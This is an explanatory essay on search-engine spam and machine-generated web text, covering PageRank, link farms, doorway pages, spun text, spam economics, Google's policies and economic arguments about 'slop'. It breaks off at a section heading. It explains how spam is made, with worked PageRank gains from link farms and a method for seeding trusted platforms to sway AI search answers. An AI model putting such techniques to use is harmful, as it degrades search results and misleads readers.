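# Search-engine spam, machine-generated text and the quality of writing on the web

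## What search-engine spam is, how it is made and who pays for it

Search-engine spam is web content that people make mainly to rank high in search results, with little concern for whether it informs readers. They make it for money. Advertisers pay website owners for visits, and shops pay them a commission when a visitor goes on to buy something, so a page near the top of the results can earn money even if it is useless.

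Spam is the abusive part of search-engine optimisation (SEO), the practice of shaping a page so that search engines rank it higher. Much of this work is harmless. A clear title and a page that loads quickly help both the search engine and the reader, and Google publishes advice on both. People disagree about where the abuse begins. In *Web Spam Taxonomy*, a 2005 survey of spamming techniques, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina counted as spam anything that raises a page's ranking "without improving the true value of a page". By that definition, they thought most professional optimisers were spammers.

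Search-engine spam is almost as old as web search. In May 1996 the *Boston Herald* reported on "spamdexing", in which site owners loaded their pages with hundreds of irrelevant words. Two years later Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the paper that introduced Google, complained that some companies specialised in manipulating search engines. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina estimated that 10 to 15% of the web was spam, based on three hand-checked samples from 2002 and 2003 in which it made up between 7% and 18% of the pages or sites. So the web held a good deal of worthless text long before late 2022, when language models came into wide use. These programs, which learn from a very large body of writing how to produce more of it, have cut the cost of a passable page to a few cents or less.

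### How a search engine finds and ranks a page

Google's search engine works in three stages, the first of which is crawling. The web has no central register of its pages, so a program called Googlebot finds new ones by downloading pages Google already knows about and following their links. Site owners can also submit a list of their pages. Googlebot does not download every page it discovers.

Google then indexes the pages. It analyses the text, title and images of each one, groups pages whose content is nearly the same, and picks one from each group to show. It stores the results in its index, a database spread over thousands of computers. Google leaves some pages out of the index, and gives low quality as one of the reasons. A spammer's straight copy of somebody else's article will probably end up in the same group as the original and never appear in search results.

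In the last stage, Google answers a query by searching its index for matching pages and ordering them by relevance and quality. It uses hundreds of factors, which can include the searcher's location, language and device. Google does not accept payment for a higher ranking.

The oldest way of judging relevance is to count words. In the textbook method, a page's score for a word is the word's share of the page multiplied by the word's rarity across all pages. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina give the example of a 30-word page that contains "apple" 6 times, a share of 0.2. If 4 pages in a collection of 40 contain "apple", its rarity is 10, and the page scores 2. Replacing 6 more of the page's words with "apple" doubles the score to 4 but makes the page worse.

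Word counts alone served searchers badly. In November 1997, according to Brin and Page, only one of the four leading commercial search engines listed itself in the top ten results for its own name. Their remedy was PageRank, which treats a link as a kind of citation and gives more weight to links from pages that themselves have many. For a page A, with pages T1 to Tn linking to it, the formula is:

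PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

C(T1) is the number of outgoing links on page T1, and d is a constant that Brin and Page usually set at 0.85. Each page shares its score equally among the pages it links to. A page that scores 4 and has two outgoing links passes 0.85 × 4/2 = 1.7 to each linked page. With a hundred outgoing links, it would pass 0.034 to each. Since every score depends on other scores, the computer starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores barely change.

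Brin and Page explained the result with an imaginary "random surfer", who keeps clicking on links but occasionally gets bored and starts again on a random page. The more often the surfer lands on a page, the higher its PageRank. (Their text mistakenly gives d as the chance of getting bored. In the formula, that chance is 1 − d, or 15%.) PageRank therefore measures how the web's links point to a page, not how well the page is written.

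Google now uses far more than this. The fullest public account comes from notes of calls its engineers held with lawyers and an expert during the US government's antitrust litigation over Google Search. In the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), Nayak put the number of raw signals at over 100. One of them, Navboost, records how often people clicked on each page for each query over the latest 13 months. He said Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are easy to manipulate. The US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) lists the three basic ingredients of relevance as the links pointing to a page, the words on it, and how long visitors stay before returning to the results.

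Pages also get a score for quality, or trustworthiness, separate from relevance. Kim described this score as largely fixed, whatever the query, and tied mostly to the site. PageRank is still one input to it. According to a line from the court's September 2025 ruling, reproduced by the trade news site Search Engine Roundtable, most of the quality signal comes from the web page itself. If so, spammers have more to gain from a machine that can imitate the look of a good page than from one that can only pile up links.

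### The main kinds of spam

Each kind of search-engine spam fakes something that raises a page's ranking. Keyword stuffing fakes relevance by repeating the words that people search for. An example in Google's spam policies repeats its subject in lines such as "You can get limitless credits for app store right here on this website." Some spammers hide the repetition from human readers by using white text on a white background, and others scatter the search terms through a copied article to make them harder for a filter to spot.

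A link farm is a set of pages that exist to link to another page and make it look popular. The 1998 formula shows why this worked. Suppose a spammer puts up 1,000 pages that nobody else links to, each with a single link to the page he wants to promote. Each starts with the 0.15 that the formula gives every page and passes on 85% of it. Together they raise the target's score to about 128, compared with an average of 1 for pages on the web. If the target then links back to all 1,000 pages, part of its score returns to it through them, and its score rises to 460. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina list that arrangement among the best a spammer can build.

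Link farming is harder now. Kim described today's PageRank as a measure of distance from a known good source, and a farm that no reputable page links to is a long way from any. Brin and Page had anticipated this defence, suggesting that misleading the system would be nearly impossible if the surfer restarted from chosen pages instead of random ones. Spammers responded by looking for links from pages that already have a reputation. Some buy the links, and others buy expired domain names, because links to the old site stay in place after its owner has gone. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a survey of machine-written websites, found that the former address of the Center for Governmental Studies, a nonprofit, had become a blog on subjects from weather to tattoos.

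Doorway pages are near-identical pages that each target a slightly different search and all lead to the same place. A locksmith with one van might publish "Emergency locksmith in Derby", "Emergency locksmith in Lincoln" and two hundred more, changing only the town and giving the same telephone number on each.

Spun text is copied text that a program has reworded so that it no longer matches the original. For example, "how to fix a leaking tap quickly" becomes "how to repair a dripping faucet speedily". A cruder method is to stitch together sentences from many sources. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) reports an AI-run audit of a Slovak-language web corpus, which found that one network of such pages on Google's free Firebase hosting service accounted for 1,408,437 pages, or 5.3% of the corpus. Its addresses contained phrases such as "how to get rich" in Slovak, and its pages combined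 scraps of finance glossaries, news and unrelated questions and answers, sometimes changing language halfway through. The pages passed the language filter with high confidence, and the filter for near-duplicates missed them because no two were alike.

Language models have made it possible to produce an entire site at once. He and Govindan used a detector, a program that estimates from wording patterns whether a machine wrote a text, to look for sites whose prose was mostly generated. The largest group they traced to one owner had 18 sites on recipes, home and lifestyle, all using the same advertising account. Each site stuck to one narrow keyword, such as eggs, and credited every article to a single invented author with an AI-made portrait. The sites held between 8,358 and 26,316 posts each, over 290,000 in all. Unlike stitched text, such pages are grammatical and stay on their subject. Sometimes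 the only clue is a careless mistake, as on one car-maintenance site where every guide from after ChatGPT's launch began with a stray formatting marker that a model puts in front of web code.

A newer kind of spam targets the answers that search engines and chatbots now compose from several web pages. Readers often stop at these answers, so the spam can work even if hardly anyone opens the spammer's articles. According to *GEOHunter* (2026), a study of one network that tries to influence these answers, the method differs from search spam because it doesn't need a high-ranking page. The spammer only has to get an article into the pages that the engine draws on. He can publish it on established platforms that the engine already treats as reliable, and repeat the claim from many accounts to improve the odds.

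### Who pays, and what a page has to earn

Most of the money comes from advertising or affiliate commission. For advertising, a site owner signs up with a network such as Google's AdSense and adds its code to the site. The network places advertisements on the pages and passes on part of what the advertisers pay, and this income rises with visits. For affiliate commission, the owner puts a personal tag in links to a shop, and the shop pays the owner a percentage of any sale that follows. If a shop paid 4% commission on a $50 product, the owner would earn $2 per sale. If one visitor in 200 bought it, 1,000 visits would bring in $10.

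Other customers pay for spam too. He and Govindan found 32 identical-looking generated sites with no advertisements or affiliate links. All 32 linked to sites in the Russian network SAPE, whose members pay for links that raise their search rankings. Many more generated sites belonged to businesses selling their own services, such as plumbers, heating contractors and clinics. In the study's broad sample of the web, 79.6% of generated sites had a clear financial motive, compared with 59.9% of other sites. Among sites that Bing returned for how-to searches, the shares were about equal, and commercial motives were common in both groups. Some generated sites, including one-author blogs on bird care and gemstones, had no visible income.

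The same study suggests that generated sites make their money from one-time visitors. Only 3.1% of them had links for subscriptions or donations, compared with 8.6% of other sites, and 2.3% used newsletter tools or similar means of keeping an audience, compared with 7.1%. They used AdSense more often than other sites did (16.9% compared with 12.1%) and more selective advertising networks less often.

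If a page makes its money from one-time visitors, the number of visits it needs to break even is its cost divided by the income from one visit. At an illustrative rate of $10 per 1,000 visits, or one cent each, a page that a person wrote for $20 needs 2,000 visits, while a generated page that cost 2 cents needs two. The owner also no longer has to guess which subjects will draw readers. A thousand generated pages cost $20 together, so the owner breaks even if one gets 2,000 visits and the other 999 get none. At these rates, the 290,000 posts on the 18 sites would have cost about $5,800 to generate and $5.8 million to commission from people.

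Documented prices for text vary widely. OpenAI's list prices in autumn 2026 were $0.50, $10 or $50 for a million tokens of output, depending on the GPT-6 model. A token is a word or part of one, and 1,000 words of English come to about 1,300 tokens. *AI Content Is 4.7x Cheaper Than Human Content* (Law, 2025) reported a survey of 879 marketers by Ahrefs, which sells SEO tools. The marketers put the average cost of a blog post at $611 when a person wrote it and $131 when AI did. Kim recalled that the content farms of the late 2000s, which mass-produced cheap articles to match popular searches, paid students 50 cents an article.

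| Text | Cost | Visits needed at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration: page written by a person | $20 | 2,000 |
| Illustration: generated page | 2 cents | 2 |
| Blog post written by a person (Law) | $611 | 61,100 |
| Blog post written with AI (Law) | $131 | 13,100 |
| Content-farm article, late 2000s (US Department of Justice) | 50 cents | 50 |
| 1,000 words, GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 0.07 cents | fewer than 1 |
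| 1,000 words, GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.3 cents | 2 |
| 1,000 words, GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 6.5 cents | 7 |

The illustrative 2 cents is therefore realistic for raw text. The marketers' $131 is thousands of times higher, presumably because it includes the time of people who plan, check and edit the post. Only publishers who put out unreviewed text save that much. The comparison with a $20 page also overstates the saving somewhat, since the spammer's alternative was often the 50-cent article, which GPT-6 Sol can produce for about a fortieth of the price. That is still a large drop, but mass-produced pages were already profitable when people wrote them.

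Text is also only part of the cost of a site. He and Govindan found that paid plans for AI website builders cost from $20 to $120 per site, though hosting can be free, as in the Slovak network. A page also earns nothing until a search engine has crawled it, indexed it and ranked it high enough for someone to click.

### What Google forbids

Google responded to the content farms in 2011 with a change to its ranking system that it nicknamed Panda. Its current rule against mass-produced pages dates from March 2024, when a policy on "scaled content abuse" replaced an older one focused on automatically generated content. The new rule applies whether pages are made by automation, people or both, according to Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024).

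Under the current text, Google counts it as abuse when a publisher turns out pages in bulk mainly to manipulate rankings, with no real aim of helping users. Google says this typically means large amounts of unoriginal content of little or no value, "no matter how it's created". Its examples include:

- using generative AI to make many pages without adding value for users
- scraping other sites and disguising the result by translating it or swapping in synonyms
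- stitching together content from different pages without adding anything
- spreading the material over several sites to hide its scale.

Sites that break the rule may rank lower in the results or not appear at all. Google finds them with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. PPC Land, a trade publication, reported in 2026 that Google had also widened its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search results.

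So Google judges pages by their purpose and value, and using a language model does not in itself break its rules. In separate guidance, Google describes generative AI as useful for researching a topic and for adding structure to original work. The rules allow a generated page that answers a question well and prohibit publishing ten thousand handwritten pages that add nothing. Likewise, Google objects to affiliate pages that copy the shop's own descriptions but accepts those that offer original reviews or testing.

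Google cannot see why a page was made, so it has to infer the purpose from signs such as scale, repetition and lack of effort. It also employs human raters to help assess quality. Search Engine Journal quotes their instructions, which describe automated tools used as a "low-effort way" to produce many pages that add little or nothing to what is already on the web. Raters therefore have to judge effort and usefulness, and both are harder to judge from the page when the text is generated and fluent.

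### Where "slop" came from

The popular word for such text is "slop". Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) traces it from "soft mud" in the 1700s to food waste in the 1800s, and later to rubbish in general. According to Scientific American, people were using it for AI output by 2022 at the latest. O'Toole's *Word* (2024), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, cites a *Rolling Stone* article from January 2024 that called "synthetic information" a polite name for AI-generated slop. The word caught on that May, when a poet and technologist who posts as "deepfates" wrote on X that "slop" was becoming the term for unwanted AI content, just as "spam" had become the term for unwanted email, and the software developer Simon Willison took this up on his blog.

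Willison (2024), in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, does not call everything a model writes slop, only text that is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". He later told *The Guardian* that he hoped the name would do what "spam" had done and make clear that publishing unreviewed AI text is bad behaviour. When Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year in December 2025, it defined the word by low quality and large quantity. Willison's definition depends on whether anyone checked the text or wanted it, which a reader often cannot tell. Neither definition comes with a test, though researchers have since tried to devise one.

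### The three views

Everyone in the debate agrees that generated text has become very cheap to produce, but they disagree about the effects. Some hold that it displaces careful writing, meaning text whose author took trouble to be accurate, clear and useful. Others reply that filters keep most of the bad text away from readers, and that the benefits to people who could not easily write before outweigh the remaining harm. A third group blames search ranking and advertising, which rewarded worthless pages when students wrote them for 50 cents and would still do so without language models.

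Much of the dispute is about facts, such as how much of the web's text is now machine-generated, how much of that text readers see in search results and AI answers, and whether it is worse to read than what people write. People also disagree about whether writers, editors and readers accept less clarity than they used to, whether careful writers are losing their audience, their income or their reasons to write, and whether the public is reading less overall.

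## The view that cheap text drives out careful writing

On this view, cheap text can drive out careful writing even if no reader prefers the cheap text, because worthless pages compete for the same visitors and cost almost nothing to make. Erik Hoel argues in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Here lies the internet, murdered by generative AI* that AI is replacing writers by being cheaper, though people had feared it would do so by being better. One of his examples is *Sports Illustrated*, which the news site Futurism caught publishing articles under the names of invented writers. One article warned that volleyball is hard to take up "without an actual ball to practice with". Hoel says such articles made money anyway.

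In *It's the End of the Web as We Know It* (2024), Judith Donath and Bruce Schneier argue that AI threatens to destroy the system in which publishers choose writers and bring them human readers. The designer Frank Chimero adds in *Selling Lemons* that this can happen without anyone behaving badly, because platforms, sellers and buyers can each make sensible choices for themselves and still end up with something none of them wanted.

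### The argument step by step

The case rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. A careful page costs far more to produce than a poor one.
2. Readers cannot judge a page until they have spent time on it.
3. Readers' attention, and the money that follows it, are limited.
4. So as poor pages multiply, the careful writer's return falls, until some careful writers stop.

Machine-generated text costs far less than human writing. Willison (2023) noted that *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine, paid authors 12 cents a word, or $120 for 1,000 words. That is about 1,800 times what the most expensive GPT-6 model costs for the same length. No writer could live on the model's rate, though the magazine's fee is a poor guide to the hours a story takes.

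Whether readers can judge a page in advance is harder to settle. In 2026 the publisher Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after an analysis found that most of it was AI-generated. According to Literary Hub's *Why can't human editors identify AI?*, the book's editors and many of its readers had missed this. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, cites experiments in which 4,600 people tried to tell whether a person or a machine had written short self-descriptions. They were right 50 to 52% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. People who write with language models every day do much better. But this evidence concerns whether readers can tell who wrote a text, while the argument depends on their being unable to tell how good it is. Readers who can't recognise machine-generated text may still notice within a paragraph that an article is useless.

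The least disputed premise is that attention is limited. Readers have only so many hours, and advertisers only so much money. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "dilution" for what happens when the number of titles grows faster than sales.

### Akerlof's market for lemons

The economic argument behind this view is older than the web. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how bad used cars, or "lemons", can drive good ones off the market. The seller knows whether a car is a lemon and the buyer doesn't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owner of a good car, who keeps it. The cars still on sale are worse on average, so buyers offer less and more owners keep their cars.

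In Akerlof's example, the cars' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and every car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner, so every car ought to be sold. But if the price is 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell. Those cars are worth 0.5 on average to their owners and 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. Lowering the price makes the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them too. At any price, the cars on offer are worth only three-quarters of that price to buyers, so none are sold.

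The same reasoning applies to web pages, with writers in place of car owners. Suppose a careful page is worth 10 to a reader and costs 6 to write, while a poor page is worth 2 and costs almost nothing. Readers can't tell them apart, so they reward every page equally, at the average value of all pages. (On the web the reward is usually a visit.)

Suppose a careful page is worth 10 to readers and costs 6 to write, a poor page is worth 2, and writers earn the average value of all pages for each page they write. With 100 careful pages and 100 poor ones, the average is (10 + 2)/2 = 6, so careful writers just cover their costs and stay. If somebody adds 100 generated pages, also worth 2 each, the average falls to (10 + 2 + 2)/3 = 4.67, and careful writers lose 1.33 on every page. They leave, and the average drops to 2, even though each careful page was still worth 4 more to readers than it cost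 to write.

Some careful writers have lower costs than others, and in that case they leave in stages. Take four whose pages cost 3, 4, 5 and 6, alongside four poor pages. The average is 6 and everyone stays. If the number of poor pages doubles to eight, this happens:

| Careful pages | Poor pages | Average value | Writers who leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4.67 | those with costs of 5 and 6 |
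| 2 | 8 | 3.60 | the one with a cost of 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.89 | the one with a cost of 3 |
| 0 | 8 | 2.00 | none left |

With six poor pages instead of eight, two of the four writers leave and the average settles at 4, which covers the costs of the other two. So the decline does not have to end in collapse. How far it goes depends on the number of poor pages and the careful writers' costs.

People often compare this process to Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. Akerlof thought the comparison instructive but incomplete, because people can presumably tell good coins from bad, whereas the trouble in the used-car market is that buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones.

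### When checking stops being worthwhile

Akerlof's buyers have no means of checking a car. Readers and editors can check a text if they are willing to spend the time, and Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that the cost of doing so decides the outcome. Cao's subject is work that takes years of learning, such as research, which is narrower than careful writing in general. The rule is that checking is worthwhile only if:

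g × Δq ≥ c

g is how well a check separates the two kinds of work, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly), Δq is the difference in value between them, and c is the cost of checking one item. In the example above, Δq is 8, so if g is 0.5, a reader should check whenever c is less than 4. If generated text comes to look more like careful work and g falls to 0.2, checking is worthwhile only when c is below 1.6. When checking costs more than that, people stop checking and reward everything alike, and Akerlof's process begins.

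Cao concludes from this that better models can make things worse, because they make fewer obvious mistakes and a quick check catches less. Cao accepts that nobody loses if the machine's work is as good, but only for things that people simply consume. Cao thinks research is different because later research builds on it and because people learn to judge it by doing it. If fewer people do research, there are fewer competent judges, and checking takes even more effort.

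Cao supports this with cases in which checkers could not keep up. GPTZero, which sells detection software, looked at 300 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference and found invented citations in at least 50. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper without noticing. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used free program, reported that AI produced about 20% of the security reports sent to the project in 2025 and that only about 5% of all reports were valid. He considered ending the rewards he paid for them. These cases show that checking is failing in some places, but not that careful researchers or programmers are giving up as a result.

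*Clarkesworld* is the best-known case in publishing, and it supports the argument only in part. In *A Concerning Trend* (2023), its editor, Neil Clarke, reported that 38% of that month's submissions had ended in bans for plagiarised or machine-written stories. Days later he closed the magazine to new work. He reopened it in March 2023 with a program that diverts suspicious stories into a separate queue, which he reads himself. *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (Clarke, 2026) shows that total submissions and suspicious ones each rose by about 130 a month over the previous year, so suspicious stories seem to account for all the growth. The magazine still accepted slightly more stories than in 2024. Suspicious submissions had not displaced careful writers there, but they took up a good deal of Clarke's time.

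Wildhouse Publishing, a small press, recalls in *ai and book publishing* (2026) that other magazines posted a run of "indefinitely closed" notices after 2023 and that editors shifted towards sources they already trusted. Clarke had feared this would raise barriers for new and international authors. If he was right, unknown writers are the first to lose their chance, however careful they are.

### Readers and writers who come to expect less

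A second part of the argument is that people who mostly read poor text may stop expecting better, and that writers who notice this may stop trying. In *I am so f**king sick of AI slop*, James O'Sullivan describes writing as an unspoken contract in which the writer works to organise his thoughts and the reader works to follow them. In his view, a person who pastes in generated text breaks the contract, and the reader has no reason to keep to it.

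Other writers describe ways standards might slip. Gureckis (2026), in *The cost of AI Over-Gloss*, compares current academic papers with those of the typewriter era, when keeping a sentence could mean retyping a page. The older papers have shorter sentences and fewer figures, and he thinks the effort of retyping made their authors choose what mattered. Hoel accuses well-known publications of making low-quality text seem acceptable by printing it. Ben Werdmuller, in *Search engine results are getting worse, research confirms*, describes a race to the bottom in which each new page copies the junk it has to outrank.

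Readers' suspicion may also weaken the reward for careful writing. Furze (2026) argues in *AI;DR* that sceptical readers judge a careful writer who used AI in the same way as someone who pasted in whatever it produced. If they do, careful writers no longer benefit from polished prose, which used to suggest that somebody had taken trouble.

Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity*, turned a version of this into mathematics. In their model, writers choose whether to make an effort, and readers choose whether to search for good pages or take whatever comes. Both groups gradually copy whichever choice is paying better. Searching can be worthwhile only if:

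m × σ × (1 − σ) × b > c

Suppose there are 20 pages, a reader has time for 10, and a good page is worth 1 more to the reader than a poor one. Searching for good pages helps most when exactly 10 of the pages are good. The reader then finds 10 good pages instead of the average of 5 from picking at random, a gain of 5. If the effort of searching is equivalent to losing 10, readers give it up, careful writers get no more visits than careless ones, and writers stop taking care. Paying writers more per visit does not prevent this, because careless writers receive the same rate.

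Above the threshold, quality in the model can recover by itself. If pages get worse, more readers find it worthwhile to be choosy, and careful writers gain visits. In one example, where a good page is worth 3 more than a poor one and searching costs 2, the model settles at about 93% careful pages with only about 4% of readers searching. The example is generous to writers, since a careful page costs very little compared with the income from its visits, but it suggests that a few demanding readers can support quality for everyone. Chujyo and colleagues tentatively suggest that generative AI raises the cost of searching and so pushes platforms towards collapse.

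The model has no data behind it, and the readers it describes never lose their taste for good writing but stop looking for it because looking takes too much effort. The stronger claim, that people get so used to poor writing that they no longer notice or mind the difference, is still a conjecture in all of these works.

### What the argument depends on

The numbers in the worked example depend on the assumptions that writers have no reputation, nobody ranks the pages, and readers cannot tell the pages apart. Each is partly false on the web, and the less accurate these assumptions are, the weaker the argument is.

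Akerlof listed arrangements that protect buyers, including guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licences. A brand helps because a disappointed customer can stay away next time. A newspaper or newsletter with regular readers can therefore earn more than the average reward, so the argument applies less to it than to a page that strangers reach once through a search and never visit again. Even a brand is imperfect protection, since its owner can sacrifice its reputation for quick income, as *Sports Illustrated* did.

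Search ranking can change the result of the example, which assumes that readers meet pages in proportion to their number. Suppose 90% of pages were poor but a search engine sent 80% of visits to careful ones. The average value of a visit would be 8.4, and careful writers would do well. A search engine that favoured poor pages could drive out careful writers even if most pages were careful. The amount of generated text on the web therefore cannot prove or refute the argument without evidence on which pages readers open.

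Writers can also try to prove that their work is careful. Lecture notes from MIT pair Akerlof's result with a rough inverse, the "full disclosure principle". If sellers can show their quality easily and convincingly, the best will do so, then the next best, until buyers assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. Online, however, many of the obvious proofs, such as a named author with a photograph and biography, are as easy to fake as the text.

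*Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (2024) also starts from the concern that bad content drives out good, but its model, which makes different assumptions, has a stable outcome in which human creators remain in the market.

Several findings would count against the argument:

- careful writers' numbers and earnings hold up in the fields where generated text has grown most
- readers can pick out the better page from a title or a few lines, and visits move towards it
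- readers become choosier as average quality falls
- experts can separate careful work from imitations routinely and cheaply, in large volumes, which Cao accepts would challenge the theory.

Falling income among careful writers would be weaker evidence for this view than it seems. Readers who stop at an AI answer don't visit the pages it draws on, and that would reduce writers' earnings even if they faced no competition from poor pages.

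## The view that filters contain low-quality text and that cheap writing tools bring gains

Some economists and writers on technology accept that cheap writing tools are filling the web with poor text but still expect readers to gain. They argue that people read only the small part of the web they find through search engines, editors and trusted names, so more bad pages need not change what they read. They add that nobody can predict which works will turn out well, so more attempts produce more good ones. The tools also help people who lack time or fluent English to publish. If this view is right, careful writers can still find readers despite the growing number of poor pages.

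### Volume and readership

The argument about filters is older than language models. In a 2008 talk, published in text form as *It’s Not Information Overload. It’s Filter Failure*, Shirky (2010) recalled that by the 1500s a literate person could already get more books than anyone could read in a lifetime. Publishers had a reason to choose carefully among manuscripts, because they paid for a print run before selling any copies. Posting online costs almost nothing, so nobody has to choose beforehand, and the sorting happens after publication.

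Shirky concluded that people feel overloaded when their way of sorting information breaks down, which can happen after quite a small increase in volume. When he checked his own email, spam that seemed to have doubled had grown by only 25%, but that was enough to defeat his filters.

In *AI Slop and Human Play*, Virginia Postrel expects filters to control machine-generated text as they did spam. Around 2000, junk messages threatened to make email nearly useless. Programs then appeared that estimate from a message's words how likely it is to be spam, and email services now have them built in. She suspects that an AI agent will similarly identify slop for each reader.

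*Information Overload*, an essay on the website Edge, adds that online filters leave some pages unselected but delete none. A bad page therefore does readers no harm until a filter selects it. The essay describes three filters that people already use: an editor who reads widely and passes on what matters, a program such as Google's that ranks pages by other people's choices, and a system that learns one person's interests.

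Reputation can work as a filter too. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* reports an experiment with readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The researchers showed a randomly chosen group how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Those readers came to trust the news slightly less, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, yet their daily visits to the newspaper's digital content rose by 2.5% immediately afterwards. Five months later the newspaper had kept 1.1% more of the subscribers in that group, which cut subscriber losses by about a third. So fear of fakes can lead people to read a source they know more often. But the experiment concerned images and an established newspaper, and the same fear might well hurt writers who have no reputation.

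Critics doubt that filters can keep up. According to Columbia IGP's *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (2026), the volume of AI slop is overwhelming people's attention and the institutions that sort information. Shirky himself thought that every filter is temporary and needs regular retuning, so his argument does not show that the next one will be ready in time.

Nicholas Carr makes a different objection in Rough Type's *Situational overload and ambient overload*. He agrees that search engines have become good at finding a needle in a haystack. But a good filter also turns up many more things that a reader would like to read, and Carr thinks this abundance is what people mean when they complain of overload. Even a perfect filter would therefore leave a careful writer competing with plenty of other good writing.

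Poor text can also hurt readers who never choose it, if it makes everything else harder to find. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) puts this into a formula. A reader who buys good human work gains:

θ × q − p − Φ(D)

Here q is the work's quality, θ is how much the reader cares about quality, p is the price, and Φ(D) is the search cost, which grows with D, the volume of AI-generated content. Suppose a book is worth 10 to a reader and its price is 6. If the search cost is 1, she gains 3. If extra volume raises the search cost to 5, she would lose 1, so she gives up. In the model, when search costs rise steeply enough with volume, making generated text cheaper leaves society worse off even though prices fall. How steeply search costs rise in practice can't be determined from the model.

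### More attempts, more good work

Jason Crawford, who writes the newsletter Roots of Progress, argues that people usually make something when they expect it to be worth more than it costs. When costs fall, people make more things, and average quality drops because many of the extra ones would not have been worth the old cost. Crawford doesn't praise the low-quality work, but he thinks valuable work gets made along with it. Twelve publishers turned down *Harry Potter*, and he asks how many good books never found the one editor who would take them. His own newsletter had about 50 subscribers for its first two and a half years and now has over 50,000. He might have stopped if it had been expensive to run.

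The best evidence for the argument comes from music. Aguiar and Waldfogel, in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, studied what happened when digital recording and distribution made songs cheap to release. The number of new songs tripled between 2000 and 2008. Information available at release explained only about a third of the differences in songs' later success, so some songs that record companies would once have rejected became popular. If companies could predict hits perfectly, the extra songs would all have been ones that few people wanted. Aguiar and Waldfogel used sales in 17 countries to estimate how much listeners would have lost without the extra songs. In a post for the LSE Business Review, they put the benefit at nearly twenty times what it would have been if success were predictable.

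The same reasoning applies to books. Suppose that 100,000 appear each month and 1% are worth reading, which makes 1,000 good ones. Cheap tools then add 200,000 more, of which only 0.1% are good. That makes another 200, so readers have 1,200 good books to choose from, although the good share has fallen from 1% to 0.4%. (The totals are close to the real ones for e-books on Amazon, which rose from about 100,000 a month in 2020–22 to over 300,000 by late 2025, according to NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026). The good shares are invented.)

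The obvious reply is that each good book has become harder to find. Somebody who picked books at random used to need 100 tries on average and now needs 250, or 2.5 times as many. Crawford and others answer that nobody picks at random. Suppose readers rely on reviews and sales rankings, which together pass 90% of the good books and 1% of the others:

| | 100,000 books a month | 300,000 books a month |
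|---|---|---|
| Good books | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Good share | 1% | 0.4% |
| Tries per good book, at random | 100 | 250 |
| Tries per good book, if the filter passes 1% of the others | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Tries per good book, if the filter passes 0.4% of the others | 1.4 | 2.1 |

With the filter, the flood of books makes readers try fewer than two extra books for each good one. The filter would have to get 2.5 times better at keeping out the rest to eliminate those extra tries. Crawford thinks engineers should work on this by building better discovery tools with AI's help, and he also expects readers to become more deliberate about what they read. The economics blog Conversable Economist says, more carefully, that a wider choice of middling books is a modest gain if people can easily ignore the bad ones. Cao argues that this is harder when the bad ones are fluent.

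The argument also depends on the new works varying a good deal in quality. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, point out that if AI-written books are all of similar, low quality, hardly any will be very good and readers will gain little. Suppose that 1,000 existing books have normally distributed quality scores with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about 100 score above 1.28, and that 4,000 new books average −0.5. About 150 of the new books will score above 1.28 if their scores vary as much as those of the existing books, but fewer than one will if they vary half as much.

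On their podcast episode *The Economics of Book Slop*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin wondered whether language models, which favour the most likely next word, make passable books easier to write but outstanding ones rarer. Music may therefore be a poor guide to books, because cheap recording let more people make their own songs, whereas many new books may come from the same few models.

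A reader can't get through even 1,000 good books a month, so an increase to 1,200 would help her only if one of the extra 200 suited her better than anything she had before. That is plausible for novels, and Crawford emphasizes that writers can now serve small audiences with unusual tastes. It is less plausible for the how-to pages that fill search results, where one clear answer is usually enough. Reimers and Waldfogel found in a later version of their study, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), that books written with AI had increased the benefit to readers "only modestly".

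Spammers can also profit from making many attempts. A commenter on *in defense of slop*, the copy of Crawford's essay on the forum LessWrong, described a YouTube channel of generated *Simpsons* recaps that put out 10 to 15 videos a day. Almost all failed, but now and then one drew hundreds of thousands of views, enough to make up for the rest. The commenter thought this made it harder for other people to get noticed. An occasional hit shows that a work caught people's attention, but it doesn't show that the work is good.

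### Writers who could not easily publish before

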